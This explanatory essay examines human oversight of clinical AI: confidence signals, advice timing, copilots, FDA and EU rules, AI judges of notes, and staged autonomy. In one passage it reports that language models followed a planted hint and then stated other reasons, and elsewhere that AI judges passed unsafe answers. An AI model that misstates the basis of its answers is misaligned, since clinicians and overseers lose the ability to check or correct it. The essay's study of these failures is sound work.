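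The claim about confident mistakes is harder to defend. When the AI was wrong and the signal was high, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people who saw no signal. They followed it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. The signal did help when it was low for a wrong answer. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleadingly high signal, and a better signal would be high for fewer errors.

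To use this method, a hospital would need a large record of the tool's past recommendations and whether each was right. If the tool was right for eight out of ten similar children, its true accuracy for them could be from about 44% to 97%. A broader definition of "similar" supplies more cases but fits each patient less well. A two-year-old who takes a drug that weakens her immune system might be grouped with mostly healthy children, for whom advice to wait is nearly always right. The record also covers only one version of the model, so the hospital would have to start again after an update.

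Telling people where an AI fails can also change how they use it in other cases. In one experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions raised overall accuracy mainly because participants relied more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not cover. This helps only if the AI is reliable in those cases.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can hide doubtful advice instead of marking it. The virtual urgent-care system in *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) shows physicians its recommendations during a video consultation, but withholds them when its confidence is low.

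If the tool in the first example withheld its ten low-scoring recommendations, the accuracy of the advice it showed would rise from 90% to 97.5% without any improvement in the model. The doctor would handle those ten cases alone. If she would get seven of them right, withholding the advice stops a less accurate tool from changing her mind. If she would get only five right, she loses help she could have used, which is more likely when the question is outside her field. An evaluation of such a system therefore has to include the cases in which it gave no advice.

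When the tool shows nothing, the doctor may also not know whether it has low confidence, has found nothing to report, or has failed, as AI Consult's early pop-ups sometimes did. A short message that the tool has no confident recommendation would solve this.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and reached almost the opposite policy. Participants made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. In their analysis, the best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. Hospitals can't readily let AI decide cases while clinicians remain responsible for every decision. But the result casts doubt on hiding uncertain advice, since people may examine it more carefully than confident advice.

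### The AI's opinion before or after the clinician's

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. The trial used a customised version of GPT-4, with the same cases and scoring as an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which ordinary GPT-4 made little difference. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who completed up to six cases in an hour.

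In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the model's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first wrote their own answers using conventional resources, then pasted them in with the case, read the model's response, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also show either group a comparison of the two opinions, with a critique of each diagnosis.

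| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

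This is weak evidence for showing the AI's opinion first. Because the AI scored higher than the physicians alone, simply following it more would have raised their scores, as with interface B in the earlier worked example. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12, but some of the improvement may come from looking at the case again.

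Content steering also made the AI's opinion less independent when it went second. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A better design would run the model on the case alone and reveal its answer only after the physician has recorded hers, so that neither opinion could influence the other before they are compared.

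Committing to an answer before seeing an AI's prediction gives limited protection against the AI's errors. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged possible skin cancers before and after seeing the prediction. Their average accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but it fell on every case where the AI was wrong. AI output can also affect confidence more than decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that after seeing the output, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings, usually upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no second reading without AI for comparison, so the output may not explain all of these changes.

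### Advice during the consultation

A real-time copilot shows suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, so she can't finish forming her own view first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test with 13 family physicians in Madrid. Each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by GPT-4o, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. The copilot listened, consulted more than 1,000 guidelines, and kept updating a list of possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The physicians could see this list in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, and had no other diagnostic aids in any of them. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

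Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The copilot also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it, so the study's counts show how often they would have agreed with it anyway:

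| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot right: physician's first diagnosis agreed | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 |
| Copilot wrong: physician's first diagnosis agreed | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 |

The bottom row is the overreliance signal mentioned earlier, which is not statistically significant on its own. The two rows together are more worrying, because seeing the suggestions increased agreement by about as much when the copilot was wrong as when it was right. There is little sign that physicians could tell the difference, though the samples are too small to rule out some ability to do so. Physicians still did better overall because the copilot was right more often than wrong.

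Real-time advice can influence which facts the doctor collects, a risk that trials with written cases can't measure. If the copilot suggests a viral infection, she may not ask about a stiff neck. The copilot's only input is the conversation, so it would lack that fact too, and its continued agreement would be little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

The copilot appeared to help most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the most difficult quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 in the easiest. But the researchers measured difficulty by how often unassisted physicians had got each case right, with only about three such attempts per case. If those physicians happened to get a case right, it counted as easy, and the copilot could only match or worsen their result. The reverse holds for cases they happened to get wrong. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if the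 copilot helped equally with every case. The researchers rightly call the analysis exploratory, and it is not enough to justify switching the copilot on only for hard cases.

### Time, false alarms and lost advice

Consultations with the copilot took 35 seconds (10.7%) longer on average, which adds more than 15 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 30 patients. The increase can be much larger for trainees. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students took 505 seconds per case with a language model and 287 without it, but they also found the correct diagnosis far more often with the model.

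Asking physicians to answer first probably takes time too. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI-second group spent 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

A good signal can save time by reducing the number of checks. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, the earlier two-minute check exposes 80% of errors. A doctor who checks everything spends 50 minutes per error caught. If she checks only the 230 red lights, she spends 460 minutes and catches 32 errors, or about 14 minutes per error. But five out of six red lights mark correct advice. A doctor who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss them, as clinicians do with drug alerts, and if she checks only one in four she will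 catch about eight errors.

The hospital could make the light more selective. If it turned red for half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, about one red light in three would mark an error. But 25 wrong recommendations, rather than ten, would appear without a red light. The better setting depends on how serious the errors are and how many checks doctors will carry out. A hospital might reasonably accept many false alarms about doses of a dangerous drug but very few about the wording of a letter.

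Hospitals also need to watch for signals that save time by discouraging checks. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes nine physicians who reviewed AI outlines on spinal scans. When they could see where the model was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust ratings and review times can't show whether the physicians concentrated on the doubtful areas, as intended, or looked less carefully at everything else.

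Falling override rates are just as ambiguous. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a confidence scheme as a success because overrides fell from 87.6% to 33.3%, and to 1.7% for predictions made with 90% to 99% confidence. If those scores are calibrated and average 95%, then 5% of the predictions are wrong. Even if every override caught a wrong prediction, clinicians would have accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

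## Human oversight as a safeguard: the argument and the law

Confidence scores, traffic lights and delayed advice all leave the clinician to catch the model's errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization likewise recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it.

The argument for human oversight is that when a model gives wrong advice, the advice can't harm a patient until a clinician acts on it, and a competent clinician will see that it is wrong and do something else.

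Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that human oversight works only under four conditions. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician must have knowledge of the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. The clinician also needs to know enough medicine to judge the advice.

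All four conditions must hold at once. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41% (0.8⁴). In practice they probably tend to fail together, because a doctor with no time also has little chance to intervene, so the true share would be higher than 41%, but at most 80%.

### A treatment plan and a stroke

In one invented case, a family doctor reviews a model's treatment plan for a patient with newly diagnosed diabetes. In another, a patient arrives at an emergency department unable to move one arm, and a model recommends a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can save brain tissue if a clot is causing the stroke, but it can also cause fatal bleeding.

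The family doctor has more time to open the guideline, ask a colleague or phone the patient the next day, though with 30 patients a day she won't do this for every plan. In the emergency department, brain tissue is dying while the doctor checks, so checking can do harm.

The emergency doctor treats strokes regularly and may know the main reasons to withhold the drug by heart, while the family doctor may be reading a plan from outside her usual field. But neither is likely to know much about where the model fails. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health and Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians. Of these, 89% had used AI for work in the past year and 20% had had any formal training in it, so at least 69% had used it without formal training. Training does not guarantee that doctors will catch the model's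 errors either, since flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training.

Both doctors have the authority to refuse, but refusing can bring extra work and legal risk. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, she may be liable for the delay.

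Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. Skipping the biopsy is then better for the patient when the chance of cancer is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If legal risk leads the doctor to weigh a missed cancer twice as heavily, she will skip the biopsy only when the chance is below 1 in 41, or 2.4%. Patients whose chance of cancer is between 2.4% and 4.8% then get a biopsy that protects the doctor more than it helps them.

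A new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. Such a law could protect a doctor whose employer discourages overrides, but it wouldn't by itself remove the risk of a lawsuit.

The two cases differ most in the chance to intervene. The doctor can usually stop a wrong drug in the diabetes plan at the next visit, but nobody can remove the clot-dissolving drug once it is in the blood.

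The argument for oversight is therefore fairly strong for a familiar outpatient decision that a doctor can reverse, weaker for an outpatient decision outside her field, and weakest in an emergency. Even in the best case, oversight only reduces errors. In trials that deliberately included wrong advice, clinicians accepted a good deal of it even when they had minutes to consider it.

Some errors also can't be detected from any single case. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, call this kind of oversight more symbolic than protective, partly because it assumes one neutral reviewer, who may not detect harm to particular groups. Suppose a model misses 5% of serious infections in one group of patients and 10% in another. A doctor who sees 20 such infections in each group can expect one miss in the first and two in the second, a difference she could hardly distinguish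 from chance. A health system that sees 2,000 in each group can expect about 100 misses in the first and 200 in the second.

### What US law asks of the clinician

US law builds the oversight argument into its definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device, and so escapes the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
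2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance does not bind companies, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

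For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The agency warns against giving clinicians too much detail and suggests putting the information that matters most to the decision first.

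The FDA also considers automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no alert appeared. The agency holds that urgency worsens this bias and leaves the clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion.

The guidance includes examples close to both invented cases. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, if a clinician reviews, revises and finalises it. The same applies to software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, if only one option is clinically appropriate. But software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug remains a device.

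Cases between these extremes are less clear. The law firm Covington noted that the 6 January version did not define "time-critical", and the current one doesn't either, though its examples give some indication. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can escape enforcement, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm, Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule about doctors. Medical experiments since then give the FDA a better case that wrong advice misleads clinicians, although most did not test whether urgency makes the effect worse.

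A more serious weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what developers intend their software to let clinicians do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask for proof that clinicians catch errors. A product could therefore meet the criterion even if its users accepted half of its wrong advice, and the FDA would not have checked that advice before the product was sold. The exemption makes good sense for a list of drug interactions, which a doctor can look up elsewhere, but it is harder to defend for a model that writes a whole treatment plan.

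### Whether a model's stated reasons are its basis

A language model can produce reasons for any recommendation, so it matters whether those reasons count as the "basis" that the clinician must be able to review. The guidance doesn't settle this. It mentions AI among the methods a developer might describe, but contains nothing specific about language models.

The basis could mean the evidence that justifies a recommendation, such as a guideline passage and the patient's test results, or whatever caused the software to produce it. If a program recommends a statin whenever cholesterol exceeds a threshold, the two are the same, because the threshold both justifies and causes the advice. With language models, they can differ. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, models followed a planted hint and then usually gave other reasons for their answers.

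Most of the guidance fits the first meaning. The FDA suggests identifying guidelines by date or version and describing how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. A tool that prints the current guideline beside the relevant test results could do this, regardless of how the model reached its output.

One of the FDA's examples fits the second meaning better. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because clinicians can't learn which key variables influenced its recommendations. A language model's account of its own reasoning can't reliably identify those variables.

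Stated reasons alone are therefore weak support, whether "basis" means the evidence for a recommendation or its cause. If it means the evidence, the clinician needs the source as well as the model's description of it, and if it means the cause, that description may be false. Reasons should count only as far as she can check them against the guideline and the patient's record. Even then, she would need the developer's test results to know how often the tool is wrong.

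### The oversight duty in EU law

In the US, a clinician's ability to review software helps exempt it from regulation, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight one of the requirements for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices.

Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match three of the four conditions well, but the act sets no minimum time for review.

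*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the oversight duties to software that helps to read prostate scans. Uncertain scans would go to manual review, and users could override the software and send any case to a radiologist. If an image were poor, the user would escalate the case and record why. The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation requires safety mechanisms that could imply an override, but it does not specifically require human oversight.

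The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices in December 2026. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also note that the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, so the duty may never apply to some of the tools doctors use most.

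### More text than clinicians can review

Checking what language models write puts particular pressure on clinicians' time. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. At two minutes a note, checking a million notes would take about 33,000 hours, which is a full week's work for more than 800 people. The clinicians who saw the patients share that work, but a doctor who has 30 visits a day would still spend an hour of each day on it.

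Developers and hospitals therefore use AI judges to grade the text. Their grades may determine which notes a clinician reads or which version of a product goes live. Replacing a panel of experts with one openly available judge changed which clinical text was preferred in 41.7% of the pairs compared. Choosing at random would have changed it in half, assuming no ties. The figure comes from one judge, and some pairs may have been close, so it isn't a general error rate for AI judges. But a team that used this judge to choose between two versions would often have picked the one the experts liked less.

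Model judges can also be far too lenient. In an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system, judges grading each answer pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did.

An automated judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five safe ones still agrees with clinicians on 90 notes. If a doctor reads only the notes that this judge flags, she will never see the unsafe ones and so cannot use her authority to override them.

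Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of the notes an automated judge has passed, without knowing its verdict. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

### What patients expect from the safeguard

Many patients accept medical AI if a doctor can overrule it. Thompson reports that 56% of the 5,330 US adults surveyed by West Health and Gallup were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated this acceptance, since just 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions a doctor could override.

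For decisions about medication, patients were about equally comfortable with AI deciding if a doctor could override it (49%) and with a doctor deciding with some help from AI (45%). The share fell to 11% when no doctor was involved.

Public attitudes to AI in healthcare vary with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 47% of US adults were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, 3% were open to AI doing it alone, and 41% were not open to it at all. When Pew asked more generally about AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable.

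The surveys show what patients will accept, but they don't show whether the safeguard works, because a patient can't see whether her doctor had 20 seconds or ten minutes to read the model's plan.

### Designing and measuring oversight

Some critics want to rely less on the individual clinician. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that current US oversight depends too much on clinicians reviewing each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Others reply that hospitals can create the conditions for good oversight and measure whether it works.

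Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose that before launching a tool, hospitals test how clinicians respond to wrong advice from it. After launch, hospitals would track how often clinicians follow wrong advice, how long they spend checking and how many outputs remain unresolved. Each measure would have a person responsible for it and a preset limit that triggers a response, such as restricting the tool.

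In a review of past visits to 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). Clinicians had apparently kept 48 of those recommendations out of the final record. The other 67 appeared in it, though they didn't necessarily injure anyone. In 118 visits, reviewers judged that a risk present beforehand had gone completely, so a hospital would have to weigh the harm against that benefit.

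These figures show that a hospital can measure oversight, and that oversight may stop fewer than half of harmful recommendations. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has tested their scheme in practice, and that there is little evidence such governance reduces harm to patients.

### Autonomy in stages

Another reply is to let a model do more only as evidence about it accumulates. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels. At the first, the model only watches for problems and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations, and people review all of its output. At the third, it can act directly in a few defined situations, under continuing supervision.

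Clinicians' acceptance of a model's recommendations is poor evidence for promoting it. If a hospital promoted a model because doctors accepted 95% of its recommendations, it might be rewarding persuasion, as with interface B in the earlier worked example. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a better source of evidence, silent deployment, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. The hospital can then compare that output with the patients' outcomes, which the model did not influence.

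Showing that serious errors are rare takes many cases. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 prescription refills, a hospital would need to observe about 3,000 refills in a row with no serious errors.

Patients also distinguish between tasks. In the Pew survey, 17% were open to AI ordering refills on its own, and 3% were open to it diagnosing on its own. Professional bodies are starting to make similar distinctions. KFF reports that a group convened by the Federation of State Medical Boards is drafting nonbinding recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision.

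### The cost of reviewing everything

Requiring clinicians to review every output takes time from their other work, even if it seems the safest policy. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching oversight to clinical risk. For example, staff might audit administrative work afterwards but check treatment decisions before acting on them.

Suppose a doctor has an hour to review 120 outputs, 20 of which could cause serious harm if wrong. If 5% of the outputs in each group are wrong, there is on average one error among those 20 and five among the other 100. Assume a two-minute check catches 80% of errors, a 30-second check 30% and a 12-second check 10%.

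| | Serious errors caught | Minor errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every output | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Two minutes on the 20 risky outputs, 12 seconds on the rest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Selective review catches fewer errors overall than equal review, but more than twice as many serious ones. It depends on knowing which outputs are risky. If software makes that choice, a dangerous output that it misclassifies as low-risk gets only 12 seconds of review.

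In an emergency, the delay caused by even a good review can do more harm than the review prevents. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without waiting for approval, because the patient could die in the meantime. Testing therefore has to establish its safety before a surgeon implants it. A model that recommends a clot-dissolving drug would need comparably strong evidence, because the doctor at the bedside has too little time to make up for missing evidence.
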